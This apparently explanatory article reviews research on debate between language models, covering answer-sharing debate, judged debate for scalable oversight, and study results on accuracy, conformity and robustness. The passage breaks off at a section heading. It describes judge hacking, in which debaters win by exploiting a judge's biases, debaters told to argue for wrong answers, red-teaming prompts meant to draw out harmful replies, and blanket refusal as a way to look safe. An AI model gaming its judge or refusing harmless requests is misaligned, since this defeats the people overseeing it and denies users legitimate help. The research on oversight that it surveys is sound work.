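# Whether debate between language models makes them more truthful or more robust over repeated rounds

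## What debate between language models is and what could improve

Debate between language models covers methods in which two or more language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text of their own) respond to one another's arguments before anyone settles on an answer. Some researchers use it to get a better answer than one model gives alone. Others use it to supervise models on work that a person cannot easily check. The open questions are whether debate makes answers truer, whether it helps a judge who follows the argument decide more accurately, whether it makes the models harder to mislead, and whether any such gain keeps growing with more rounds.

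Suppose someone asks two models how long a night train takes if it leaves at 21:40 and arrives at 06:15. One model answers nine hours and 35 minutes. The other objects that 21:40 to midnight is two hours and 20 minutes and midnight to 06:15 is six hours and 15 minutes, so the total is eight hours and 35 minutes. The first model redoes the sum, finds that it counted an hour too many, and changes its answer.

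If the objector had said just as confidently that the journey took seven hours and 35 minutes, and the first model had adopted that figure, an observer would have seen the same challenge, revision and agreement. An agent (a running copy of a model with its own instructions) conforms when it adopts its peers' answer because they hold it, regardless of how good their reasons are. Much of the evidence on debate depends on distinguishing conformity from real correction.

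### Answer-sharing debate

The train example is a small answer-sharing debate, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, put the same question to several copies of one model, and each copy answers alone. They then paste the other copies' responses, including the reasoning, into each copy's prompt (the text a model receives before it writes) and ask for an updated answer. The experimenter can repeat this step any number of times. A round is one turn by every participant.

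Nobody presides over this kind of debate, and the group itself produces the result. No agent has a side to defend, so any of them can drop its answer at any moment. The hope is usually that the agents converge. If they still disagree at the end, Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in the conference version of the same paper, take the majority answer. They also made debates shorter or longer by changing the wording of the instruction. One version asks for an update based on the other agents' opinion, and another treats this opinion as "additional advice".

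Yilun Du, the paper's lead author, and his co-authors hoped that the copies would catch one another's mistakes and drop facts they could not agree on. In *Multi-AI collaboration helps reasoning and factual accuracy in large language models*, Gordon (2023) quotes Du describing the set-up as an environment that "compels them to delve deeper into the crux of a problem".

Debate in which models share answers combines features of two simpler procedures, majority voting and self-correction, so it may beat a single unrevised answer even if the arguing contributes nothing. In a majority vote, the experimenter collects several independent answers and takes the most common one, which helps when wrong answers vary and right ones agree. In self-correction, a model revises its own answer without seeing anyone else's. A fair comparison between debate and these procedures should also use about the same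 amount of computation for each. Three agents that answer once and revise once produce six responses, so their debate should be compared with a majority vote among six independent answers.

### Judged debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) started from a different problem. People can train a model by rewarding behaviour they approve of, but only while they can tell good behaviour from bad. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Julian Michael, a computer scientist at New York University, described the difficulty as supervising a system on a task beyond the supervisor's own ability. Researchers call work on this problem scalable oversight.

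The 2018 proposal is a game with two agents and a human judge:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.

The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one agent gains, the other loses. The judge might be told to choose the agent who said the most useful true thing. Rebuttals, the turns that reply to the other side's argument, matter most because they can narrow the dispute to a point the judge can settle. A judge who found the whole train problem too hard could still check the one step from 21:40 to midnight. Irving and colleagues hoped that in this game it would be "harder to lie than to refute a lie", so that telling the truth would be the surest way to win.

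In the original game, the agents choose what to argue for, so nobody has to lie, which Irving and colleagues count as a strength. Many later experiments assign the sides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tells each debater to defend one of two opposing statements for three rounds and never concede. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) tells a debater to argue for its answer whether or not it thinks the answer is true. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had their models argue for the right answer exactly half the time. They also showed the full story behind each question only to the debaters, to simulate debaters more capable than the judge.

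Assigning sides is convenient because it guarantees that one debater argues for the wrong answer. An experiment with assigned sides can show whether a judge recognises the truth when a debater has to argue against it, but not whether a debater would argue for the truth if free to choose a side.

In some versions, one model (the proposer) offers an answer, the other (the critic) assesses or attacks it, and the judge decides whether the answer is right.

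The usual baseline for judged debate is consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) describes it as the "non-adversarial baseline". In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols*, the consultant's instructions are to convince the judge even if its answer is wrong. Because consultancy involves persuasion without an opponent, a judge who does no better with debate than with consultancy has gained nothing from the opponent.

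These differences make the claim that "the debate worked" ambiguous. Models in an answer-sharing debate aim to agree, but debaters who aren't allowed to concede will never agree, so only the judge's verdict counts.

### Learning from the judge's verdict

One use of debate is to help a judge answer the question at hand, but Irving and colleagues mainly intended it for training models. In their plan, a model learns by debating and can afterwards state its answer without a debate.

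Debaters can be trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a number called a reward, and is adjusted slightly to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. In judged debate, the reward comes from the verdict. After the judge picks a side, training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine what it writes) to favour the arguments that won. This takes more debates than human judges can read, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict what the human would decide and letting it judge most of them.

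The opponent usually comes from self-play, in which copies of one model play the opposing roles and each learns from the result. Programs that play chess and Go at superhuman strength learned this way. Self-play is attractive because the difficulty adjusts to the model's skill. Both sides start as beginners, and as one improves, the other must improve to keep up.

Any reward can lead to reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the intended task better. In judged debate, this typically takes the form of judge hacking, where a debater wins by exploiting the judge's systematic errors, such as a bias toward long or indignant arguments, instead of by making a correct case. A debater's win rate can therefore rise because its arguments have improved or because it has become better at exploiting the judge.

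### Three meanings of "repeated rounds"

People who say that models improve by arguing repeatedly may mean any of three processes. A formula from Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2025), in *RedDebate*, helps to keep them apart. Their agents debate how to respond to prompts that someone has designed to draw out harmful answers, a practice known as red-teaming. The response of agent $n$ in round $t$ is

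$$r_n^{(t)} = D_n(X, M_S, M_L)$$

where $X$ is the prompt, $M_S$ is a short-term memory holding what the agents have said so far in this debate, $M_L$ is a long-term memory holding lessons from earlier debates, and $D_n$ is the agent itself, weights included.

Adding rounds to a single debate only lengthens the short-term memory, $M_S$. Asad and colleagues clear this memory when the debate ends, so an agent with no other memory would start the next prompt in the same state as it started the last one.

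Holding more debates with memory adds to $M_L$. After each debate, a separate evaluator labels every response safe or unsafe. If any response is unsafe, another component writes a short explanation of the flaw and stores it. When a similar prompt appears later, the system retrieves the most relevant explanations and shows them to the agents, without changing the underlying model.

Training changes $D_n$. One variant of *RedDebate* fine-tunes each debater, continuing its training on the accumulated lessons so that they are stored in its weights. Reinforcement learning through self-play also changes the weights, but it uses wins and losses instead of written lessons.

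We can't infer much about one of these processes from evidence about another. For example, a model might gain nothing from a fifth round of debate but a lot from training on five thousand debates. Irving and colleagues give a reason to think memory should make no difference in judged debate: players who already play a zero-sum game optimally gain nothing from recalling past games. But language models are far from optimal players, so whether memory helps them has to be tested experimentally.

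### Three things that might improve

The agents' answers might become more accurate. Accuracy is the natural measure for answer-sharing debate and for a trained proposer.

The judge's verdicts might become more accurate even if the debaters learn nothing. When sides are assigned, one of the two debaters must defend the wrong answer to the end, and the debate still succeeds if the judge recognizes that the answer is wrong.

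Debate might also improve robustness, which is how well an agent, a group or a judge keeps to correct or safe behaviour when others try to mislead it. A group can be accurate when all its members are honest but far less accurate when one lies, so high accuracy in a debate among honest members is weak evidence of robustness.

An agent can also appear robust just by never changing its mind, since no bad argument will persuade it. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, argue that a model should resist harmful persuasion but also accept persuasion that would improve its answer. In the train example, a stubborn model would have kept its answer of nine hours and 35 minutes. Safety training has a similar problem, because a model that refuses every request never gives a harmful reply. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play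 Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use an attacker that disguises harmful requests and rewrites harmless ones to look suspicious. The reward penalises the defender both for producing harm and for refusing a harmless request.

### What would show that defences grow more sophisticated

Another hope, beyond greater accuracy, is that agents which argue repeatedly will develop more sophisticated defences. Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues give an ambitious version of this idea in their 2023 online book, *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*. In the chapter "Deliberative Arms Race", they describe DebateGPT, a model that learns by debating itself and so must keep outdoing its own latest arguments. They also offer a useful way to think about the strength of a defence, which they call bounded defensibility. It is the amount of computing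 effort a set of arguments can withstand before an opponent defeats it. On that view, a more polished defence is an improvement only if it takes more effort to defeat. The debating instructions that evolve in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) become longer and more elaborate over the generations, but that alone doesn't show how well they hold up under attack.

If added rounds within one debate make agents more robust, an agent with the right answer should yield less often to a misleading argument late in the debate than to an equally strong one early on. Simply counting how often agents yield in each round would be misleading, because the agents still holding the right answer in round five are those that did not yield in rounds one to four, and they may have been firmer from the start. A better test would give the same new misleading argument to two copies of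 an agent, one fresh and one that has already argued for several rounds, and check that the experienced copy still accepts sound corrections.

An agent that remembers lessons from earlier debates should resist unfamiliar attackers better than the same agent with its memory wiped. Reusing attacks from those debates is a poor test, because the agent can pass by recognising them. One of the memory designs in *RedDebate* turns lessons into rules that reject a matching prompt before any agent responds. These rules may well make the system safer, but they would not make the agents better at defending a position.

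Liu and colleagues describe a training cycle in which the attacker finds a weakness, the defender learns to close it, and the attacker has to look for another. If this cycle makes the defender more robust, later versions should withstand attackers that took no part in the training, without more needless refusals. The win rate within self-play can't confirm this, because both sides would improve together and the defender might win about as often at the end as at the beginning.

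Later versions should also face the attackers from earlier stages, because models can forget how to counter them. Irving and colleagues worry about a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, lose the skill of exposing lies from lack of practice, and then one wins by lying again. Bricman and colleagues raise the same problem for DebateGPT, which might master the latest techniques but lose to a cruder, earlier version of itself.

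## Exchanging and revising answers: whether accuracy rises with each round

Each exchange in an answer-sharing debate is supposed to increase the number of agents with the right answer. Experimenters run these debates in slightly different ways, and some of the differences determine whether extra rounds help.

### The standard procedure

Each agent answers alone, then reads the others' responses and revises its own. The exchanges continue for a fixed number of rounds or until the agents agree, and the program that runs the debate takes the most common final answer as the result.

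Bao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Sharing*, write the revision step as

$$x_i^{t+1} = U_i\left(q,\; x_i^t,\; X_{-i}^t\right)$$

where $q$ is the question, $x_i^t$ is agent $i$'s response in round $t$, $X_{-i}^t$ is the set of its peers' responses, and $U_i$ is the agent's way of updating. In practice $U_i$ is a language model with a prompt that ends in something like "update your answer". Nothing in the formula marks which responses are correct, so any improvement has to come from the model's own ability to tell good reasoning from bad.

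Round one here means the models' independent answers. Some researchers start counting at the first exchange, so their "one round of debate" is round two here.

Du and colleagues tested the procedure in 2023 on arithmetic, school word problems, chess moves, biographies of computer scientists and exam questions, mostly with three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds. Accuracy rose from about 67% for a single agent to 82% on arithmetic, and from about 66% to 74% on the facts in the biographies. Arithmetic accuracy kept rising until about the fourth round, then levelled off. In some debates the group reached the right answer even though every agent started with a wrong one, which a vote on the first answers could not have done.

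### Why exchange alone may change nothing on average

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, analysed a simple mathematical model of revision in which debate brings no expected gain in accuracy. Each agent stores its belief as a count for each answer, as if it had already seen that many pieces of evidence for it. An agent with three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one has a belief of 3/5 in the right answer, and gives that answer with the same probability. When it reads its peers' answers, it adds one count to an answer for each peer that gave it.

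Suppose this agent reads three answers from peers with the same belief. On average 1.8 of the three are right, so its expected new belief is

$$\frac{3 + 1.8}{5 + 3} = \frac{4.8}{8} = 0.6$$

which is where it started. The numbers make no difference. With $n$ counts, a belief of $p$ and $m$ peer answers, the expected new belief is $(np + mp)/(n + m)$, which is always $p$. After one round the agents' beliefs will differ from one another, but if they all hold equally many counts and all read each other, the expected average across the group stays at $p$ however long they continue. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

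The agent's belief changes in each debate, even though the average stays the same. In 64.8% of debates, two or three of the peers are right, and the agent's belief in the correct answer rises to 0.625 or 0.75. In the rest, it falls to 0.5 or 0.375. The agent therefore moves toward the truth in most debates, and someone reading the transcripts would see many convincing corrections. The falls are less frequent but larger on average, so they cancel the rises exactly.

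If three independent agents are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote raises accuracy to $0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$. If the same agents first read one another's answers, update their counts and answer again, the vote on their second answers is right about 64.5% of the time. The exchange doubles the number of responses but slightly lowers the vote's accuracy, because the agents' answers now depend on one another. A vote on six independent answers, with ties broken by a coin toss, would be right 68.3% of the time.

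The result depends on several assumptions, and real debates break most of them:

- Agents in the model see answers and no reasons. A real agent can check an argument, as in the night-train example, where the objection pointed to a sum that anyone could redo.
- Every peer answer gets the same weight, right or wrong. If real agents give correct answers more weight, accuracy will rise with each round. If they give more weight to popular or confident answers, it can fall.
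- Agents learn only from their peers. A real agent can also rethink the problem, and may improve for reasons unrelated to debate.
- Peers are equally competent and make independent mistakes. Real teams may mix strong and weak models, and copies of one model tend to share misconceptions, which makes a vote less useful too.

These departures can raise or lower accuracy, so the model works best as a baseline. If accuracy rises from round to round, something beyond counting answers must contribute, and an experiment should be able to identify it.

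### More rounds compared with more agents

The broadest recent test is *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026), which ran three debate methods on nine models and 13 sets of questions. To study the number of rounds, it used an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on competition mathematics problems and a small Qwen model on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with pictures. Accuracy fluctuated or stayed flat as the rounds went on, and on the competition problems it fell slightly after the first few.

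Adding agents seemed to work better. Going from two agents to six raised accuracy from 53.4% to 56.6% on the competition problems and from 66.6% to 70.2% on MathVista. But four agents did no better than two on the competition problems, and with 500 questions per set, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance. Voting also seems to produce a similar gain. In the same study, five debating agents scored 57.0% on the competition problems, while a plain vote among five independent answers from the same model scored 56.8% using at most half as many responses.

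The main results of Li and colleagues allow a similar check across seven sets of text questions. They compared Du's method, run with three agents for two rounds (at least six responses), with a vote among five independent answers.

| Model | One answer | Vote among five | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.0% | 52.6% | 53.9% |
| InternLM3 8B | 60.3% | 61.5% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
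| Qwen2.5 14B | 65.3% | 66.0% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 66.2% | 68.2% | 68.7% |

Debate beat a single answer by about two points on average, but voting alone accounted for about two thirds of that gain. The remaining gain is small, though debate beat voting for four of the five models. Debate also takes more compute than the number of responses suggests, because each revising agent must read every other agent's reasoning.

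On questions with pictures, debate scored two to five points higher than the vote, but the vote was a poor baseline there. The voters had to reason step by step before answering, which made some models much less accurate on medical images, so for four of the five models the vote did worse than a single direct answer. Compared with a single direct answer, debate ranged from about half a point worse to about three points better.

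Li and colleagues read through 100 failed debates and attributed 65 of the failures to agents reinforcing one another's mistakes. The model of Choi, Zhu and Li leaves out this effect because it treats errors as independent. In another 17 debates, the right answer came up but the final step missed it. A method that forces disagreement by making one agent play devil's advocate scored well below a single answer with the weaker models, at 38.2% against 51.0% for the small Llama.

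In *L-MAD*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave agents, each playing a different expert, an article of the Japanese Civil Code and asked whether a statement followed from it. With an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy fell as the debate went from one round to five, but rose modestly as the group grew from two agents to five.

One transcript from Nguyen and colleagues shows how a longer debate can lose a correct answer. In the first round, all three agents correctly accepted the statement that someone holding real estate as security for a debt pays its management costs unless the contract provides otherwise. In the second, one objected that the legal article has no clause about contracts, the other two agreed, and the group switched to the wrong answer. The prompts may have encouraged this, because they told the agents to critique previous answers, and an agent with that instruction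 will tend to object even when nothing is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues recommend stopping as soon as everyone agrees, which would have kept the correct answer here. It would not help a group that is unanimously wrong from the start, as happened in another transcript.

Their debates beat a vote without debate for two of the four models. The small Qwen model scored 89.4% with debate and a final vote, compared with 83.0% with a vote alone. A larger Qwen model, with 30 billion parameters, scored 88.5% when the agents had to reach a consensus, compared with 80.7% with a vote alone. But the vote without debate used only three answers, generated at a setting that makes a model's answers nearly identical each time. Voting among such similar answers adds little, and for the larger model it did no better than a single answer. The debates used several times as many responses and varied them with different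 expert roles. These gains might therefore disappear against a vote among a dozen varied answers, but nobody tested this. For the strongest model, debate scored slightly below the vote, and for the weakest it scored 4.6 points below, even in its better version.

Larger groups don't always do better, either. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared teams of three and seven on the same questions and found that the larger teams did not fail significantly less often. They made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a correct minority.

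### Where the early rounds do help

Two other studies report clear gains in the first few rounds, and in both the set-up left unusual room for them.

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, had agents speak one after another, so only the first answer was independent. Each team had one strong model and two copies of a weaker one. In a pilot with 50 questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, the accuracy of the majority answer rose until about round four and then barely changed. Agreement among the three agents followed the same pattern.

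The composition of these teams probably explains much of the rise. The weak agents have two of the three votes, so if they agree on a wrong answer at first, the majority is wrong even when the strong agent is right. In later rounds, the strong agent can persuade them to change their answers. A team of identical copies has no stronger member to correct the others, which may be why accuracy stayed flat in *M3MAD-Bench*.

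The main experiment used four rounds and four sets of questions. The weak models scored 41.3% alone and the strong ones 62.3%, while the teams scored 68.8% when the strong agent spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last. When the two sides started with different answers and the team ended on one of them, the team chose the strong agent's answer 79.8% of the time if that agent spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. The model of Choi, Zhu and Li cannot account for this order effect because it gives every answer the same weight regardless of when it arrives.

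Xu and colleagues then tried to correct the imbalance. They told the strong agent, speaking last, to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and to hold its position unless it met strong counter-evidence. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points, whereas telling the strong agent to be accommodating lowered it by 5.1 points. When they told the strong agent to hold firm and the weak agents to be accommodating, the strong agent prevailed even more often, but accuracy dropped by nearly a point, so the weak agents must sometimes have been right when it was wrong.

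The teams beat their best member, which many debating teams fail to do. It is unknown whether they would still beat that member if it were given equal compute. A four-round debate takes 12 responses, four of them from the strong model, and the study does not compare the teams with a vote among several varied answers from the strong model alone.

*From Soliloquy to Agora* (Lin, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest first-round gain. Its system, Agora-Opt, turns a business problem described in words into equations and then into code for a solver, a program that finds the best solution. Two teams, one running on GPT-4o and the other on DeepSeek-V3, first work independently. If their solvers return different values, or if one team's code fails, each team examines both solutions, revises its own and runs it again, up to three times. On ComplexLP, a set of difficult problems, the reported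 accuracy rises from 54.1% with no debate to 79.3% after one exchange.

Most of that 25-point jump probably has nothing to do with debate. The starting figure, 54.1%, is also GPT-4o's score on these problems without a team, debugging or stored examples. Lin and colleagues report that the GPT-4o team with its memory of solved problems scores 79.3% before any debate, and the DeepSeek team 78.4%. The full system reaches 81.1%, so debate adds 1.8 points to the better team's score.

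Debate contributed more on the hardest problems. On OPT-Principled, the better team scored 63% alone and the full system scored 70%. Two methods in which a model chose between the teams' finished solutions scored 52% and 59%, both lower than the better team alone. Both teams began with a wrong solution on 34% of the problems, so choosing between them could not have helped there. Debate corrected about a quarter of these cases.

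The solver may make this possible because it supplies information from outside the conversation. It runs each revision and returns a new result. But a result can still mislead. In one problem about buying cans of paint, the first team found a cost of $78.00 using whole cans, and the second found $68.06 by allowing fractions of a can. After the first exchange they swapped positions, because the first team was attracted by the lower cost and the second was persuaded that paint is sold in whole cans. They needed two more exchanges to agree on the correct answer, $78.00.

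Lin and colleagues did not test how much teams improve when each revises and reruns its own solution three times, with the same compute, without seeing the other's. Some of the repairs may therefore come from having another try. On easier problems, more rounds sometimes reduced accuracy, which fell on one set from 93.4% to 92.5% between the second exchange and the third.

### Replying to one peer's reasoning

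In the standard procedure, an agent can read three other solutions and never say what is wrong with any of them. Bao and colleagues suspected that this is why later rounds achieve so little, so their method, TrueMAD, adds a step between exchange and revision. Each agent writes a separate message to every other agent, supporting, refuting, refining or asking about that agent's reasoning. The recipient then revises as usual and may ignore the advice.

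In one test, four agents, all copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, worked over five rounds on 90 problems from AIME (an American mathematics competition for schools), on GPQA-Diamond, and on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. The researchers also measured how often wrong agents became right and right agents became wrong, and took the ratio of the two rates.

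It is tempting to read a ratio below 1 as a sign that debate does harm, and Bao and colleagues treat it as an unfavourable balance. But the break-even point depends on how many agents are right already. If a share $A$ of the agents is right, accuracy holds steady when

$$(1-A)\,p_{W\to R} = A\,p_{R\to W}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \frac{p_{W\to R}}{p_{R\to W}} = \frac{A}{1-A}$$

where $p_{W\to R}$ is the chance that a wrong agent becomes right in the next round and $p_{R\to W}$ the chance of the reverse. On hard questions few agents are right, so a low ratio is enough for progress. On easy ones the ratio has to be high just to avoid losing ground. The table gives the average accuracy of individual agents, with the break-even ratio worked out from accuracy in round five.

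| Questions | Method | Round 2 | Round 5 | Break-even ratio | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Standard | 27.7% | 29.8% | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| AIME | TrueMAD | 30.7% | 35.4% | 0.55 | 1.96 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Standard | 53.2% | 54.1% | 1.18 | 1.28 |
| GPQA-Diamond | TrueMAD | 55.3% | 58.0% | 1.38 | 1.65 |
| TruthfulQA | Standard | 77.5% | 77.9% | 3.52 | 4.31 |
| TruthfulQA | TrueMAD | 78.6% | 79.3% | 3.83 | 4.81 |

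Every measured ratio is above break-even, so even standard debate did slightly better than the counting model predicts. The margin was wider with targeted advice on all three sets. Accuracy with targeted advice was still rising in round five on the two harder sets, although most of the gain on AIME had come by round three. On TruthfulQA, accuracy levelled off after round three.

Four agents over five rounds produce 20 responses, and the advice adds 48 messages, 12 before each of the four revisions. Bao and colleagues therefore ran two controls with the same number of extra messages. In one, agents wrote general notes on the whole set of answers, which the program distributed at random. In the other, each agent wrote three critiques of its own answer. This is close to self-correction, but the agents still saw their peers' answers.

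TrueMAD beat both controls on all three sets, by an average of 2.6 points over the general notes and 3.2 over the self-critiques. On AIME, its lead over the self-critiques was about two points, which is about how much results varied between repeated runs. On TruthfulQA, agents who criticised themselves did worse than agents in the standard debate. Targeted advice therefore appears to improve accuracy more than self-correction does, though this is less certain for the mathematics problems.

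Whether debate's advantage would hold against a majority vote is an open question, because the study includes no vote among 68 independent answers, or even 20. On AIME, a single response was right 23% of the time, and a large vote might improve on that considerably. A vote adds little at the end of a debate. In the standard version, the final majority was right 29.6% of the time, slightly less often than the average agent.

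### Why long debates contain most of the successes and most of the failures

Pitre and colleagues ran 7,300 debates on subjects that included finance, medicine, ethics and programming. Of these, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those (91%) lasted more than one round. Whether this is strong evidence against longer debates depends on how many of the 7,300 lasted more than one round.

Suppose nine out of ten debates went past the first round. Of these 6,570 long debates, 3,211 would end in failure and 3,359 in correct answers. They would account for 91% of all failures and 89% of all successes because nearly all the debates were long. Their failure rate would be 49%, compared with 45% for the short ones.

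Even a real difference in failure rates between long and short debates could mislead. When a debate stops as soon as the agents agree, debates on easy questions end early and those on hard questions continue. Long debates would then fail more often even if every extra round helped. To measure the effect of extra rounds, an experimenter has to follow the same questions from one round to the next.

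Pitre and colleagues compared the first-round majority with the final answer on six of their question sets. The group's answer went from wrong to right in 20.7% of debates and from right to wrong in 3.6%. It was right both times in 35.0% and wrong both times in 40.6%. Overall, the group was right in about 39% of debates after the first round and about 56% at the end.

This is the largest improvement in this section that can plausibly be credited to debate, and it is measured against a vote, although one with far fewer responses. Some of it probably comes from new information. Some teams could look up documents, and on two sets of questions that require combining several facts, access to documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. The gain was also unusually large on the medical questions, where the first-round majority was right only 7% of the time and the final answer 63%. But on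 ethical questions, where there was less to look up, debate corrected 3.3% of the answers and changed 12.3% from right to wrong.

The same figures show why a debate can help overall and still look bad in its transcripts. About two thirds of the wrong majorities never recovered, and correct minorities failed to change the group's answer more than twice as often as they succeeded. Individual reasoning mistakes were most common in the first round. Premature agreement became more common in the second, when agents first saw each other's answers, and later rounds had more failures to correct earlier mistakes.

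Pitre and colleagues examined 500 successful debates and found at least one error in 91% of them. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both successful and failed debates. But agents stuck to a wrong reading of the question in 60% of failed debates and only 8% of successful ones, and they agreed too early in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. Some of this difference is inevitable, because a group that never abandons a wrong reading will nearly always end with a wrong answer. The equal rates of reasoning errors are more informative, because they suggest that the groups that succeeded did so by correcting mistakes during the debate rather than avoiding them.

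## Why agents give way to wrong or hostile peers

A group can lose the right answer when the agent that has it gives way to the majority. Suppose three agents work on the night-train question. One correctly says eight hours and 35 minutes, and the other two say nine hours and 35 minutes. In the next round the first agent adopts the majority's answer, so all three are now wrong. Someone who sees only the result will probably trust this unanimous group more than a group split two to one, although nobody has redone the calculation.

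An agent may also drop a right answer without conforming to its peers, either because the experimenter asked a second time or because a long prompt made it less accurate. To show that peers caused the change, an experimenter has to compare debating agents with agents that revise alone and with agents that read a similar amount of unrelated text.

### Ten copies of one model

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, made both comparisons. Each team was ten copies of one small model (Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B or Ministral 3 8B). The teams worked on GSM-Hard, a set of school word problems with unusually large numbers, and on MMLU-Hard, a set of multiple-choice questions about college mathematics and physics, formal logic, econometrics and accounting. Each team worked for three rounds and then voted.

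In the debates, each agent saw its own last answer and the answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning of all nine peers. The prompt included a warning that the peers might be wrong. In the self-correction condition, agents saw only their own last answer. In another condition, they also saw reasoning about unrelated problems. Qwen answered 1,017 GSM-Hard questions, and every other pairing of model and benchmark used 100 questions. Each experiment ran three times. The table shows how often a single answer was right, and how often the vote was right after each kind of revision.

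| Questions | Model | Single answer | Debate | Self-correction | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| GSM-Hard | Llama | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard | Llama | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

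Debate was not the best method in any row. For Qwen and Ministral, it was significantly worse than the best alternative on both benchmarks, and for Llama the differences could be due to chance. The significance tests count each question three times, once per run, so the smaller gaps on the 100-question sets are less certain than they look.

On GSM-Hard, Qwen's accuracy more than doubled with debate compared with a single answer. But agents that never saw a peer gained slightly more, and agents that read about unrelated problems gained even more, so comparing debate only with single answers would overstate its benefit. Bertalanič and Fortuna note that the unrelated text was still competent reasoning, and the agents may have learned some useful arithmetic from it. Even so, peers' work on the actual problem gave the team no advantage over the unrelated text. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times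 as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as self-correction.

This result applies to identical small models told only to weigh their peers' reasoning. Debate did beat self-criticism in TrueMAD, where each agent addresses a particular peer's argument.

### How the right answers disappeared

For GSM-Hard, the study also reports the share of questions on which at least one of the ten agents was right in each round.

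| Model | Round 1, both conditions | Round 2, debate | Round 2, self-correction | Round 3, debate | Round 3, self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 39.7% | 66.3% | 70.0% | 64.5% | 70.3% |
| Ministral | 57.0% | 59.3% | 66.0% | 53.0% | 67.0% |
| Llama | 45.3% | 48.3% | 53.7% | 48.7% | 54.7% |

With debate, Qwen and Ministral both lost ground between rounds two and three, so on some questions every agent that had the right answer gave it up. With self-correction the share never fell. (Another table in the paper puts Qwen's final self-correction figure at 65.7%, which would leave hardly any difference for that model.)

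Ministral's losses were the worst. In round three, 70% of the debating agents that had been right abandoned their answer. Across the three runs, self-correction reached the right answer in 100 cases where debate didn't. In 96 of these, at least one debating agent had been right in round one, and in 56 a majority had been.

The extra text itself seems to have made Ministral's agents perform worse, and irrelevant text hurt their performance too. The agents mostly weren't conforming to one another. Only 26.5% of their final answers matched the most common peer answer from the previous round, and they agreed with one another less after debating than after revising alone.

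Qwen and Llama behaved more like conformists. Between rounds one and three, the share of Qwen agents giving their team's most common GSM-Hard answer rose from 58.4% to 83.5%, compared with 73.0% after self-correction. Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured how often an agent's answer matched its peers' most common answer from the previous round. They report that this rate rose during the debates, reaching 73.4% for Qwen on GSM-Hard and 85.5% on MMLU-Hard by round three. Showing each agent two peers instead of nine lowered it only to 69.4% and 77.2%.

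They call this a sycophancy rate, but it almost certainly includes agents that already held the popular answer. On the four-option questions, the rate was about 25%, as expected by chance, even when the "peers" had been solving unrelated problems. A larger Qwen model with 32 billion parameters had the highest rate, 95.4%, yet none of its agents abandoned a right answer in round three. Even for the small Qwen on GSM-Hard, right agents dropped their answers 6.9% of the time in debate and 6.2% when revising alone, so the peers made little difference.

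Debating teams still did worse, and I think comparing the average agent's accuracy with that of the team's vote is the most informative way to see why. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, the average debating agent was right 56.1% of the time, slightly more often than the average self-correcting agent at 54.0%. But voting raised the debaters' score by less than three points and the self-correctors' by seven. Llama showed the same pattern on both benchmarks.

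Voting helps less after a debate because the agents that are wrong have also come to agree with one another. The group can therefore become less accurate even while its members become slightly more accurate from reading each other's work. Exchanging answers has the same side effect in the counting model of Choi, Zhu and Li.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also count it as a failure of debate when some agent has the right answer but the vote misses it. This measure is hard to interpret because, on MMLU-Hard, the vote missed more right answers after self-correction than after debate. For Qwen, at least one agent was right on 87.7% of questions after self-correction and on 74.3% after debate, so debate left fewer right answers to miss. With ten agents and four options, at least one agent will also often be right by luck.

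### Confidence and variety as remedies

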